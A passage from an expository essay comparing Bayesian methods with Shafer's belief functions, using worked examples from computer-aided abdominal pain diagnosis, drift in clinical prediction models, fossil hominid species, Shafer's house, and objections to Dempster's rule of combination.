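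Repetition also makes it clearer how to act on a probability. Suppose missing a case of appendicitis is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation. Operating then does less harm on average whenever the probability of appendicitis is above 10%, because at 10% the expected harms are equal (0.1 × 9 = 0.9 × 1). Shafer and Tversky describe known chances as betting rates at which a gambler would break even in the long run. A surgical unit with hundreds of patients a year is in a similar position, because its good and bad luck roughly cancel out and the 10% rule keeps the total harm low. Luck can't cancel out in a decision made only once, so the case for minimising average loss then needs an argument like de Finetti's. Bayesian searches for lost ships have succeeded in such cases, so repetition helps Bayesian methods but isn't required.

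### Needing fewer numbers

Even with thousands of records, a Bayesian system usually needs some assumption of conditional independence. The full joint distribution of one disease and ten yes-or-no findings requires 2,047 probabilities, and 6,000 patients would average about three per combination, too few for reliable estimates. If the findings are independent given the disease, 21 probabilities are enough, one for the disease and two for each finding.

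Bayesian networks, the structures that Pearl worked on, allow something between these extremes. A network is a diagram with arrows running into each item from the items that directly affect it, known as its parents. The probability of a complete set of answers is then a product with one factor per item:

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × P(x₂ | parents of x₂) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

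If dehydration depends on vomiting as well as the disease, it needs four probabilities instead of two, and the total rises from 21 to 23. If every finding after the first depends on the disease and the previous finding, the total is 39. Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes, used a network of this kind.

Every arrow that the designer leaves out of a Bayesian network is a claim of conditional independence, and a false claim makes the program overconfident. Suppose doctors record "pain on moving" and "pain on coughing" as two findings, but the two always occur together. Each is four times as likely in patients with appendicitis as in those without it. If the probability of appendicitis starts at 50%, the two findings together should raise it to 80%, just as one would. A program that treats them as independent counts the same evidence twice and raises it to 94%. Nobody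 would notice the error in a system that people use once. After a few hundred patients, the builders would see from the records that only 80% of those with a forecast of 94% had appendicitis, and they could add the missing arrow or recalibrate.

### Success in Leeds and trouble elsewhere

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon at the University of Leeds, and his colleagues built one of the first Bayesian systems used on hospital wards. It diagnosed patients with sudden abdominal pain by applying Bayes's theorem to their symptoms and signs, which it treated as independent given the disease. It chose among seven possibilities, including appendicitis, a perforated ulcer, and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors never find a cause.

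According to Hasman (1999), *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* dropped findings that different doctors interpreted differently and carefully defined the rest. It took its probabilities from patient records. When it used clinicians' estimates instead, the program became significantly less accurate. This result is relevant to PROSPECTOR, which relied on experts' estimates.

In 1971 the team tested the program on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. The program worked from the findings that a registrar, a doctor in specialist training, recorded on first seeing each patient. The team did not show the program's answers to the doctors treating the patients. Surgeons settled most of the diagnoses by operating.

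The program's first choice was right for 279 patients, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right for 242, or 79.6%, although that doctor often saw the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. The program recognised 84 of the 85 cases of appendicitis. It put six patients with non-specific pain into the appendicitis group, while the senior doctors put 27 there. In eight of the program's 25 failures, the patient's illness was not on its list.

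The Leeds system did less well in other hospitals. In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tried it in eight British centres, using probabilities drawn from 6,000 patients in 13 countries. Its first choice of diagnosis was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases they could check. They attributed the drop to the findings being collected by people more junior than the registrars in Leeds.

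The doctors in these centres did improve. The first doctor to see the patient was right in 45.6% of cases before the system arrived and 65.3% afterwards. But part of the improvement came from the paper form on which doctors recorded the findings. In the centres that tested the parts separately, the form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and the form and the computer together raised it to 64.8%. Sutton's review of such trials, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), recommended concentrating on forms and feedback to doctors instead of the computer.

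In a second paper that year, *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?*, Sutton reported a test on 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The program diagnosed 48% to 59% of them correctly and an amended version 56% to 62%, compared with 65% for the clinicians. Sutton concluded that systems using Bayes's formula had no useful role in diagnosing acute abdominal pain. The figures justify only a narrower conclusion, because the same formula had worked in Leeds, where the patients and the people examining them were different.

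*Systematic reviews of clinical decision tools for acute abdominal pain* (Liu, Wyatt and colleagues, 2006) found that this was a general pattern. It pooled 32 studies of various kinds of tool and compared them by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a positive result in patients with the disease divided by the odds in patients without it. The ratio was about eight times higher in tests at the hospital where the tool was built than at independent centres, although the estimate was rough, ranging from 3 to 15. After an eightfold drop, a tool that had been right for 90% of patients with the disease and 90% of those without it would be right for about 76% of each group.

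Hasman gives two reasons for the trouble. Hospitals have different referral policies, so they see the diseases in different proportions, which changes the priors. Doctors in different places also used the same medical terms to mean different things, which changes the likelihoods.

### When the chances change

A change in the priors can change the decision. For example, a test might be positive for 90% of patients with a disease (its sensitivity) and negative for 90% of patients without it (its specificity). In a hospital where 10% of patients have the disease, 1,000 patients would include 90 true positives and 90 false positives, so a patient with a positive result has a 50% chance of having the disease. In a clinic where only 1% have it, there would be 9 true positives and 99 false positives, and the chance is about 8%. Under the rule of operating when the chance of disease is above 10%,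 a patient with a positive result would have surgery in the hospital but not in the clinic.

The repair is simple. The odds of an event with probability *p* are p/(1 − p), and the corrected odds are

new odds = old odds × (prior odds in the new place / prior odds in the old place)

In this example the old odds are 1, and the prior odds fall from 1/9 to 1/99, so the new odds are 1/11, a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. If there are several diseases, the program multiplies the probability of each by the ratio of its new prior to its old one, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

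The correction is enough if the diseases have become more or less common but each still produces the same findings as often as before, and if someone knows the new priors. It would not be enough if, for example, family doctors began to send in only patients with tender abdomens. Nearly every patient at the hospital would then have that sign, so it would no longer help to distinguish those with appendicitis from those without.

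In *ARMD-Predict*, Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues (2026) tested the correction on a problem close to MYCIN's, estimating whether an infection will respond to a given antibiotic before the laboratory results are back. They trained models on data from three of four American medical centres and applied them to the remaining one, repeating this for each centre. In five comparisons, the rate of resistance at the new centre differed from the training rate by at least three percentage points. The correction improved four of these five and reduced the average gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across them from 0.061 to 0.037. However, the researchers used the new centre's actual rate, which a hospital adopting the system would have to estimate.

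The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, so it repairs only errors of that form. Outcome records can show whether a model's error has that form. *Validation of a prognostic model for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD)* describes a lung disease model with such an error. On more recent patients, the true odds were about a third higher than the model's, and the error was much the same for high and low forecasts, so raising all the odds by a third would fix it.

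Forecasts can also become too extreme, which statisticians measure by the calibration slope. The slope is 1 for a well-calibrated model. If it is 0.71 and nothing else is wrong, patients with a forecast of 90% have the event about 83% of the time, and those with a forecast of 10% have it about 17% of the time. Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor cannot correct this, because the first group's odds need to be lowered and the second group's raised.

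Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a slope of 0.71 in a working system. The study followed four prediction models through 18 to 24 months of routine clinical use, during which nobody altered them. One model predicted whether a hospital patient would go into intensive care within 24 hours. It made 1.24 million forecasts for about 105,000 patients, and the share who went into intensive care stayed between 8.7% and 9.1%. Although this looks like the stable, repeated use that Shafer described, the slope fell from 1.01 before the model went into use to 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 after that. The model still ranked patients fairly well. If you picked one patient who went into intensive care and one who did not, the chance that the first had the higher forecast fell only from 82% to 78%.

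The decline was most closely correlated with missing and late data, such as laboratory results that had not arrived when the model ran. It had little to do with changes in patient demographics. These correlations don't establish the cause, and staff who act on a warning may prevent the event, which makes a good forecast look like a mistake. Still, the study suggests that conditions are constant only if the hospital keeps recording evidence in the same way, as well as treating similar patients.

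Other studies also found drift, to different degrees:

- *A global log for medical AI* (2025) describes a model that Clalit Health Services used to predict who would need hospital care. After a change of kit in March 2023, one of the model's inputs drifted for 18 months.
- *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) cites seven models of acute kidney injury that ranked patients equally well for nine years but lost calibration, partly because the injury's frequency changed and partly because its relation to the findings did.
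- In *Prospective validation and real-time implementation*, a model of deaths after surgery got only modestly worse in live use.
- *High Time for Pathology AI* cites a study of 128 pairings of a model with a dataset, from several fields, in which 91% got worse over time.

Strictly constant chances therefore seem to be uncommon, at least in medicine, but repeated use can make changes detectable. If a rate falls from 80% to 70%, about 200 new outcomes will usually reveal it. Kopanitsa's intensive-care model handled more than a hundred new patients a day, and their outcomes were known within three days, so its maintainers could have recalibrated it many times. Recalibration requires re-estimating only two numbers, a slope and a general level. If outcomes arrive more slowly than the chances change, the records will be out of date.

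Someone also has to collect the outcomes. According to *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025), only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration have a plan for surveillance after release. When the US Navy tried out a program for diagnosing abdominal pain aboard submarines, crews sent in too few cases to give much hope of validating it, according to the Navy's report, *Computer-Assisted Diagnosis Program for Acute Abdominal Pain*.

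### Which cases are of the same kind?

Every frequency in these examples comes from counting cases of the same kind, and somebody has to decide which cases count as the same kind. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues cite a study of the bacterium *E. coli* in which the share of samples that responded to the antibiotic ciprofloxacin ranged from 64.5% to 95.1% between hospital units. If the hospital-wide figure were 80%, it would be off by about 15 percentage points for patients in the units at either end. A doctor could also divide patients by age, recent antibiotic use or season.

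The cases in a narrower class resemble the patient more closely, but there are fewer of them. Dividing 2,500 records into 100 classes of 25 raises the standard error for a rate of 80% from 0.008 to 0.08 in each class. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. His rule doesn't specify how much data counts as reliable, or which rate to use when a patient belongs to two classes with different rates and there are few records of people in both.

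Bayesian statisticians often take a weighted average of a small group's rate and the overall rate. If 60% of 25 samples in one hospital unit responded to the drug, against 80% in the whole hospital, they might treat the hospital's rate as worth another 25 samples and arrive at 70%. The right weight depends on how much the units' true rates differ, which they can estimate from the records if there are enough units.

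At Leeds, de Dombal's team defined the class by admitting to the trial only emergency patients whose pain had begun within the past week and who could describe what had happened. Elsewhere, Hasman notes, a clinician had to judge whether a patient was suitable for the program, since it covered only a few diseases. The designer of a Bayesian network makes a similar choice in deciding which arrows to draw, because an item's probability depends only on its parents. These choices are all design in Shafer's sense, and people have to make them before they can count anything.

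Shafer's comparison of a case to a game with known chances also includes this sorting. A Bayesian who thinks of probability as a degree of belief can treat the recorded frequency as strong evidence about the patient without calling it the patient's true chance, but the frequency still depends on how someone sorted the cases.

Repeated use lets people test how cases are sorted into groups, but only against features that someone has recorded. If the hospital forecasts an 80% response to ciprofloxacin for every patient, its forecasts can be well calibrated overall while being 15 points too high in one unit and 15 points too low in another. Nobody could discover this from records that left out the unit.

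## Why should unusual combinations of knowledge favour belief functions?

Records help only if the same kind of case comes up often enough to count. Even if the road department has years of records on Fred and separate records on the thermometer, it may have almost none on mornings when the two disagree. If they disagree once a winter, it takes 25 years to collect 25 of them.

Shafer (1981), in *Two Theories of Probability*, suggested breaking the evidence into parts that draw on separate small worlds of experience, judging each part as if it were the only evidence, and combining the resulting belief functions by Dempster's rule. This uses Fred's record and the thermometer's without the three extra numbers that the Bayesian argument needed, which perhaps nobody has the relevant experience to estimate.

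Belief functions still require a judgment about whether the sources go wrong independently. In a variation on the example, Shafer supposes that Fred can look at the thermometer and has a 90% chance of being careless if it is broken. Fred is still truthful 80% of the time and the thermometer still has a 99% chance of working, but belief in slippery streets drops from 0.04 to 0.005. But a judgment of independence is easier to justify than a joint frequency, because someone can know that Fred hasn't been near the thermometer without ever having seen the two disagree.

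### How many species lived at East Turkana?

Shafer and Tversky (1985), in *Languages and Designs for Probability Judgment*, the published version of *Weighing Evidence*, tried both methods on a question that nobody will face twice. In 1978 the palaeontologists Alan Walker and Richard Leakey described skulls from the region east of Lake Turkana in Kenya. The skulls were between one and two million years old and belonged to hominids, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives. They came in three forms:

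- a robust form, with massive jaws and a brain of about 500 cubic centimetres;
- a slender form, with a similar brain but without the wide cheekbones;
- a large-brained form, with small jaws and a brain of about 850 cubic centimetres, which matched *Homo erectus* skulls from Java and China.

All three forms lived at the same time. They might have been three species or one very variable species. Or two of the forms might have been one species and the third another, which can happen in three ways. Under the robust–slender hypothesis, for example, the robust skulls came from the males of a species and the slender ones from its females.

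Walker and Leakey's evidence consists of three arguments. First, some theorists held that once a hominid species has acquired culture, no other hominid species can live alongside it, which favours a single species. Second, the differences in shape are strong evidence against putting the robust and large-brained forms in one species, and weaker evidence against the other pairings. Third, the Far East has yielded many large-brained skulls but no robust or slender ones, which would be odd if the large-brained form belonged to the same species as either.

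For the Bayesian analysis, Shafer and Tversky used the theoretical argument to set the priors and treated the other two arguments as new evidence. Nobody can say how often three extinct species would differ by this much, but Bayes's theorem needs only likelihood ratios, which here compare the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis with its probability under three species. Shafer and Tversky set these ratios by imagining themselves as the palaeontologists, and stressed that they weren't qualified to do so.

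| Hypothesis | Prior | Ratio for shape | Ratio for the Far East | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One species | 0.75 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0006 |
| Robust–slender | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.1998 |
| Slender with large-brained | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| Robust with large-brained | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| Three species | 0.10 | 1 | 1 | 0.7993 |

Multiplying along each row and dividing by the total, 0.1251, gives posteriors of about 0.80 for three species and about 0.20 for the robust–slender hypothesis.

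For the belief-function analysis, they gave each argument its own masses:

- **Theory:** 0.75 on one species and 0.25 on the whole frame.
- **Shape:** 0.5 on three species, 0.45 on "three species or robust–slender", 0.04 on those two or slender with large-brained, and 0.01 on the whole frame.
- **Far East:** 0.99 on "three species or robust–slender" and 0.01 on the whole frame.

Combining shape with the Far East puts a mass of 0.5 on three species, 0.4995 on "three species or robust–slender", and only 0.0005 elsewhere. Nearly all of this contradicts the theory's 0.75 on one species, so about 75% of the combined mass is conflict. Dempster's rule removes the conflict and divides the remaining mass by 0.25. The resulting belief is 0.50 in three species and 0.999 in "three species or robust–slender". The robust–slender hypothesis alone has a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 0.50.

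The theoretical argument has almost no effect on these results, since the beliefs would be 0.50 and 0.9995 without it. Critics object to rescaling such a large conflict, but the other evidence also outweighs the theory in the Bayesian analysis, which cuts the probability of one species from 0.75 to 0.0006.

Both analyses make it nearly certain that one of the two leading hypotheses is true, but they divide support between the two differently. The difference comes from the priors, because the masses for shape and the Far East are the likelihood ratios in another form. For instance, the robust–slender hypothesis is in sets with masses of 0.45, 0.04 and 0.01 in the shape argument, so its plausibility is 0.5, the same as its likelihood ratio. The Bayesian also had to divide the 25% of prior probability that the theory left over. The 0.80 for three species is about 0.10/(0.10 + 0.05 × 0.5). If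 Shafer and Tversky had swapped the priors of 0.10 and 0.05, the result would have been 0.50.

Treating the four remaining hypotheses alike would give each 0.0625. Treating "two species" and "three species" alike would give three species 0.125. No evidence supported either division, and Shafer and Tversky chose 0.10 for three species as a compromise. They thought the belief-function argument could be regarded as stronger because its assumptions were slightly more modest. This is true of the priors, but the other numbers in both analyses came from the same two outsiders reading the same article.

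### Trying other priors

A Bayesian can reply that when a prior is unsupported, the analyst can try several values and report the range of results. Shafer and Tversky did not do this for the fossils, but the calculation is easy to repeat with other divisions of the 0.25.

| Division of the 0.25 | Three species | Three species or robust–slender |
|---|---|---|
| 0.125 to three species, the rest equally | 0.86 | 0.999 |
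| 0.10 to three species, 0.05 to each other hypothesis | 0.80 | 0.999 |
| 0.0625 to each hypothesis | 0.67 | 0.999 |
| 0.05 to three species, 0.15 to robust–slender, 0.025 to each other hypothesis | 0.40 | 0.999 |

The last row is plausible. Before the large-brained skulls turned up in the same deposits, Walker and Leakey thought the robust and slender forms were probably one species. Someone who gave weight to that opinion could assign three species a probability below the belief of 0.50, so the belief is not a minimum probability here either.

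If each of the four hypotheses has a prior probability of at least 0.02, the probability of three species can be anywhere from 0.17 to 0.95, while the probability of "three species or robust–slender" never falls below 0.99. The reply works well in this case because the ranges support the same conclusion as the belief functions, that the answer is almost certainly one of two hypotheses and the evidence doesn't settle which. They also show that three species could be the less likely of the two.

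The drawback is that someone must decide which priors are reasonable, and the minimum of 0.02 is as arbitrary as the original division. Without any minimum, an analyst could give both leading hypotheses a prior of zero, and then no evidence could raise their probability. But only a prior that extreme avoids the conclusion, since even a combined prior of 0.01 gives the two hypotheses a combined posterior probability of at least 0.96.

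Shafer recalls that Peter Williams and then Peter Walley developed the use of ranges into a theory of its own, which Walley called imprecise probabilities. The approach is less informative when nothing is known about the prior. In the example of Fred's remark, allowing every prior from 0 to 1 left every answer possible.

Trying other values also shows when a result depends on one poorly supported number. Shafer and Tversky made up a murder case in which Gracchus is accused of killing Maevius. They put the probability that anyone else had intended to kill Maevius at 0.001, only because it seemed very unlikely, and got a 98% probability that Gracchus was guilty. Had they used 0.01, which is also very unlikely, the probability of guilt would have been 83%, and a jury might well treat those two results differently.

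### Which part of the house came first?

Shafer used both methods to judge which of the two older sections of his house north of Lawrence, Kansas, was the original building. One had an oak floor and the other a concrete floor. He found five items of evidence, mostly by accident, on occasions such as when he crawled under the oak floor to work on the plumbing and when he went up to the attic to see whether he could remove the wall between the sections.

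| Evidence | What it supports | Degree of support | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builders usually keep an old outside wall as a partition | The partition was the outside wall | 0.80 | used for the prior |
| No visible crack between the concrete under the partition and the concrete floor | The partition rests on the concrete floor | 0.98 | 100 |
| Slight footing under the oak floor | The oak floor never carried an outside wall | 0.50 | 2 |
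| Stubs of lumber in the attic above the partition | A roof once covered only the concrete section | 0.80 | 100 |
| An elderly neighbour's hesitant memory that the house was a quarry office | The concrete section came first | 0.08 | 1.5 |

The attic and the neighbour's memory each directly support the claim that the concrete section came first. The chance that at least one of them is sound is 1 − 0.2 × 0.92, or 0.816. The other three items support the claim only in combination. If the partition rests on the concrete floor, and either it was the old outside wall or the oak floor never carried one, then the concrete section came first. Otherwise someone would have had to jack up a standing wall and pour a floor beneath it, which Shafer ruled out as fantastic. The chance of that combination is 0.98 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or 0.882. His belief that the concrete section came first is therefore 1 −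 0.184 × 0.118, or 0.98. Nothing supports the claim that the oak section came first, so his belief in it is 0.

The Bayesian analysis gave a probability of 0.9998 that the concrete section came first, but Shafer found the analysis hard to carry out. He did not want to give a 20% probability to the wall having been replaced, so he raised the 0.80 for the partition to 0.96. He then divided the 0.96 equally among the three ways it could be true. The concrete section came first in two of these, so it began with a probability of 0.66 although he had no opinion on the matter. "But what can I do?" he wrote. In *Probability judgement*, a later talk about the house, Shafer (2016) said he had used the partition as his prior evidence only because he had nothing better.

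These priors had little effect on the result, however. If Shafer had started both sections at 0.5 by giving more of the 0.96 to the oak section, the concrete section would have ended up at 0.9997. The gap between 0.98 and 0.9998 came mainly from how cautiously he treated the evidence, as he recognised. In the belief-function analysis he limited the support from the attic stubs to 0.80 because there might be some explanation he had not thought of. He found it "flatly impossible" to express this caution as a likelihood ratio, and used a ratio of 100.

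But a ratio of 5 would express it. If the stubs are not remnants of a roof, their probability depends on how likely some other explanation is, and a support of 0.80 leaves a plausibility of 0.20 for that. Turning all his degrees of support into ratios like this, and starting the partition at 0.80, gives the concrete section a Bayesian probability of 0.98. So the house shows that one person found it easier to be careful with one of the theories, not that the two lead to different answers.

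Shafer found the evidence by accident, which raises a deeper problem for conditioning. The betting argument for conditioning uses a called-off bet, in which you buy a ticket on A and get your money back if E turns out to be false. The price you would pay is your probability of A given E, and the argument assumes you would still pay it after learning E. Shafer could not have set a price for a ticket that depended on the footing under the oak floor, because he had never considered that he might see it. The probability of the evidence also depends on how much detail he includes, such as the number of blocks he saw and the distances between them, and he could not say how much of that detail had influenced him.

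Bayesians told Shafer to imagine a person who had foreseen the evidence but otherwise knew only what Shafer had known before. Likelihood ratios also avoid the problem of detail, because extra detail lowers the probability of the evidence by about the same factor under each hypothesis. Shafer accepted that the ratios could be useful, but argued that the betting argument no longer guarantees them, so they have to be judged by how well they work in practice, just as Dempster's rule does. That conclusion seems right, though it gives neither method an advantage.

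The house example also weakens one part of the small-worlds argument. Fred's 80% came from a record of what he had said, but none of the numbers for the house came from a record. Shafer explained that his 0.80 for the partition was not an estimate of how often builders keep such walls, and that his 0.98 could not be a frequency, since "perceptions such as this one" were not a real category. The fossil analysis had no records behind it either. In both cases belief functions had the advantage of requiring fewer numbers, each based on one piece of evidence. An auditor or an intelligence analyst might value that, but it is a weaker advantage than having a track record for every source.

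### Single events with good evidence

The swimming race that Shafer and Tversky analysed was also a single event, yet a Bayesian analysis came naturally. Curt Langley had swum the first 1,000 yards of a 1,650-yard race in 9 minutes 25 seconds, about half a minute faster than his usual pace. His nearest rival, Cowan, was 7 seconds behind. The spectator knew Curt to be a steady swimmer who seldom started faster than he could finish. She gave him an 80% chance of keeping up his pace, with a 95% chance of winning if he did; a 15% chance of slowing down, with a 50% chance of winning; and a 5% chance of collapsing near the end, with a 70% chance of winning. His overall probability of winning was therefore 0.87.

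In a more detailed analysis, Shafer and Tversky also considered four things Curt might do and three things Cowan might be capable of, and estimated Curt's chance of winning in each of the twelve combinations. They knew nothing about Cowan except that he swam in the league, so they treated him as a swimmer chosen from it at random. Perhaps 20% of such swimmers have to slow down in the second half of the race, and 10% have the energy to speed up. This analysis gave Curt a 0.88 probability of winning.

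The belief-function version used the same probabilities for the two swimmers but no estimate of who would win where the combination left the winner in doubt. The belief that Curt would win was 0.79, the belief that Cowan would win was 0.06, and 0.15 remained uncommitted. That 0.15 is the total probability of the six combinations for which Shafer and Tversky had estimated Curt's chances, and they admitted that some of those estimates seemed pure speculation. If the six estimates could take any value from 0 to 1, Curt's probability of winning would range from 0.79 to 0.94, which are his belief and plausibility. Shafer and Tversky also tried a version that kept the 85% chance that Curt would maintain his pace but assumed no positive reason to think he would slow down. This reduced the belief that he would win to 0.765 and the belief that Cowan would win to 0.

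Nobody had records of earlier races like this one. The numbers had support because the spectator understood what makes swimmers slow down and knew how Curt usually swam. Shafer and Tversky note that someone without her knowledge could not use the same design. They also warn that a vivid story about causes can hide doubts about whether it is true. In their example, an expert wanted to know how long a project would take. Asking how often similar projects had been finished, and how long those had taken, was likely to give a less optimistic estimate than considering the team's strengths.

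The 1968 search for the submarine *Scorpion* was a more demanding case. Naval experts proposed nine scenarios for its loss, gave each a probability, and combined them with their uncertainty about its course, speed and starting position. A simulation turned these into probabilities for about 400 cells of the seabed, each about a square mile. The searchers began with the most probable cells. When they found nothing in a cell, they used Bayes's theorem to lower its probability and raise those of the others. They found the submarine on 28 October, after about five months.

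The search combined knowledge of accidents, navigation and underwater sensors, a combination that probably had little precedent, so by Shafer's forecast it looks like a case for belief functions. The experts estimated the probabilities by judgment and were too optimistic about how reliably their equipment would detect the submarine. But they had some understanding of the causes behind each number. They also needed to know only which cell to search next, and rough probabilities can rank the cells usefully. Nobody tried belief functions on the same search, so its success doesn't show that they would have done worse.

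These cases suggest that what matters is whether each number has evidence behind it. Repeated use can provide that evidence, but so can an understanding of causes or knowledge of a wider group. Shafer's forecast turned this into a rule for whole systems, but a one-time question may have well-supported numbers, as the race did, and a program that people use every day may depend on a prior that nobody has checked.

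Because a probability distribution is a special case of a belief function, an analyst can use full probabilities where there is evidence for them and leave belief uncommitted elsewhere in the same problem. For example, the belief-function version of the race used a complete distribution for each swimmer and no estimate for the six doubtful finishes.

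## Can belief functions be trusted to combine the evidence?

A program that leaves some belief uncommitted for each item of evidence still has to combine the items. Dempster's rule does this by multiplying their probabilities, discarding contradictory combinations and rescaling the rest. Critics have attacked each of these steps, and some have asked whether anyone needs the theory.

### Sources that fail together

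Shafer supposed that Fred could see the thermometer and tended to become careless when it broke. This assumption lowered the belief that the streets were slippery from 0.04 to 0.005. The table compares the chances with and without it.

| Fred | Thermometer | Chance if independent | Chance if dependent | Dependent, after rescaling | Are the streets slippery? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| truthful | working | 0.792 | 0.799 | 0 | contradiction |
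| truthful | not working | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.005 | yes |
| careless | working | 0.198 | 0.191 | 0.950 | no |
| careless | not working | 0.002 | 0.009 | 0.045 | yes or no |

Fred's report can be right only if he is truthful and the thermometer is broken. The thermometer is broken 1% of the time, and Fred is now truthful on only a tenth of those occasions, so the chance of both is 0.001 instead of 0.008. The belief removed from "yes" moves to "yes or no", and belief in "no" stays at 0.95.

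Dependence distorts the result more when two sources are really the same source. Daniel's *Several Notes on Belief Combination* describes a physician who takes the same X-ray twice in one session because the first picture may not be sharp. If each picture supports a diagnosis to degree 0.8, Dempster's rule gives 0.96 for two pictures and more than 0.999 for five, although the physician learns hardly anything after the first.

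People also see dependence where there is none. A reviewer once told Daniel that two belief functions with equal numbers must be copies of the same information. Daniel's counterexample is the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910, for which someone might have a forecast from the day before, a postcard and a newspaper photograph. All three may support sunshine to the same degree and still be independent. Judging independence therefore requires knowing how the evidence came about.

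In *Statistical Evidence and Belief Functions* (1981), Teddy Seidenfeld shared many of Shafer's worries about the Bayesian theory, but he saw a serious defect in replacing conditioning with a rule of combination when the theory of belief functions has no test of independence. Shafer answered that Bayesian conditioning rests on the same kind of judgment.

This is a fair reply to a Bayesian who assumes independence without checking. However, records can reveal a false assumption in a system that people use repeatedly, but not for a combination of sources that comes up once.

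Shafer's own remedy is to add the shared cause to the list of questions, which requires someone to think of it. In his 2016 recollections, he imagines Sherlock Holmes with some evidence that a burglary was an inside job and other evidence that the burglar was tall. If an insider might have had a stool to stand on, the two arguments interact, and Holmes's frame has to include the question of whether there was a stool.

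*Combining Belief Functions Issued from Dependent Sources* offers a rule for doubtful cases. Of all the ways to combine the items, the rule selects those with the least conflict, and from these the one that commits the least belief. Combining an item with itself then changes nothing, so the two X-rays give 0.8. But two independent witnesses also give 0.8, so the analyst loses the extra support their agreement deserves.

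### What the reports themselves reveal

Walley (1996), in *Measures of uncertainty in expert systems*, argues that Dempster's rule requires a stronger assumption than Shafer admitted. If you know that Fred has not been near the thermometer, you can conclude that he and the thermometer fail independently in general. But the rule requires them to be independent given what each has just reported, and the reports can change how much you should trust either source.

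Suppose 100 people are equally likely to have committed a crime, and two witnesses who have never met name the same person. Each witness is truthful half the time and otherwise picks a name at random. Dempster's rule gives a belief of 0.75 that this person is guilty, which is the chance that at least one witness is truthful. Bayes's theorem gives 0.99, because two random picks would rarely match.

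If the user of belief functions then adds the prior of 1% for each suspect as a third item of evidence, the belief drops to 0.04. Dempster's rule treats it as a coincidence that the guilty person is the one whom truthful witnesses would have to name, but not that two careless witnesses gave the same name, because the belief functions contain no model of careless speech. Shafer would accept the Bayesian answer here because the example supplies such a model. Even without one, the analyst may know that careless witnesses seldom agree on a name, but the two simple belief functions can't represent that knowledge.

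In Clark, Baldwin and colleagues' *Responses to "An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty"*, John Lemmer recalled finding a similar problem with sensors. Two sensors, such as a radar and an infrared detector, may operate independently, but if both are nearly always right, their reports on the same aircraft will nearly always agree. Their accuracy makes their evidence dependent, and Lemmer concluded that nobody should use Dempster's rule on it to draw inferences about a population.

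Even independent statistical observations are not automatically suitable for Dempster's rule. Walley (1987), in *Belief Function Representations of Statistical Evidence*, identified the belief functions that let a statistician combine such observations by this rule. They form a narrow family, in which the statistician can choose only how to divide the possible values into groups and one number that sets the scale.

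### Zadeh's two doctors

The best-known objection to Dempster's rule comes from Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy logic, a theory of vague categories such as "tall". Two doctors examine a patient. One gives 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the other gives 0.99 to contusion, a bruise on the brain, and 0.01 to a tumour. Multiplying the masses gives four combinations:

- Meningitis and contusion: 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801, a contradiction.
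- Meningitis and tumour: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, a contradiction.
- Tumour and contusion: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099, a contradiction.
- Tumour and tumour: 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001.

The conflict is 0.9999. Dempster's rule removes it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by itself, so the tumour gets a belief of 1, although both doctors thought it very unlikely. The belief would still be 1 if each doctor had given the tumour one chance in a million.

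Daniel defends the rule. The first doctor put no mass on any set that includes contusion, which amounts to calling it impossible, and the second did the same for meningitis. If both doctors are completely reliable, the tumour is the only diagnosis left. A Bayesian who multiplied the same numbers as likelihoods would reach the same conclusion, so the example does not distinguish the two theories.

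Doctors are not completely reliable. Discounting allows for this by moving part of each source's mass to the whole frame. If the analyst discounts each doctor by 1%, the first has 0.9801 on meningitis, 0.0099 on the tumour and 0.01 uncommitted. The combination then no longer rules out meningitis, which gets a mass of 0.9801 × 0.01 before normalisation to cover the possibility that the second doctor's opinion is worthless. The table shows how the result depends on the discount.

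| Discount for each doctor | Meningitis | Contusion | Tumour | Uncommitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.00003 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.010 | 0.053 |

The tumour becomes the leading diagnosis only if the analyst trusts each doctor about 99.99% of the time or more. Hardly any track record could justify that much trust, so the inputs are mainly at fault. But the example is still a warning about the rule. If a program lets users enter zero without asking whether they mean "impossible", it will sometimes produce a confident answer that nobody believes.

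Daniel also points out that the doctors may not have understood what the masses meant. He supposes that the first doctor meant 0.89 for contusion, 0.01 for the tumour and 0.10 uncommitted, while the second meant 0.80 for meningitis with most of the rest uncommitted. The rule then gives contusion 0.55, meningitis 0.35 and the tumour 0.013. This looks sensible, but contusion leads largely because the second doctor left a little more uncommitted than the first, and few people could judge such a small difference reliably.

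### Other rules for conflict

Other researchers changed the rule instead of the inputs. Daniel lists what several of their rules do with the two doctors.

| Rule | What happens to the conflict | Tumour | Where the rest goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster | removed, and the rest rescaled | 1 | nowhere |
| Yager | moved to the whole frame | 0.0001 | 0.9999 uncommitted |
| Dubois and Prade | moved to the pair of answers in dispute | 0.0001 | 0.9801 on "meningitis or contusion", 0.0099 on each other pair |
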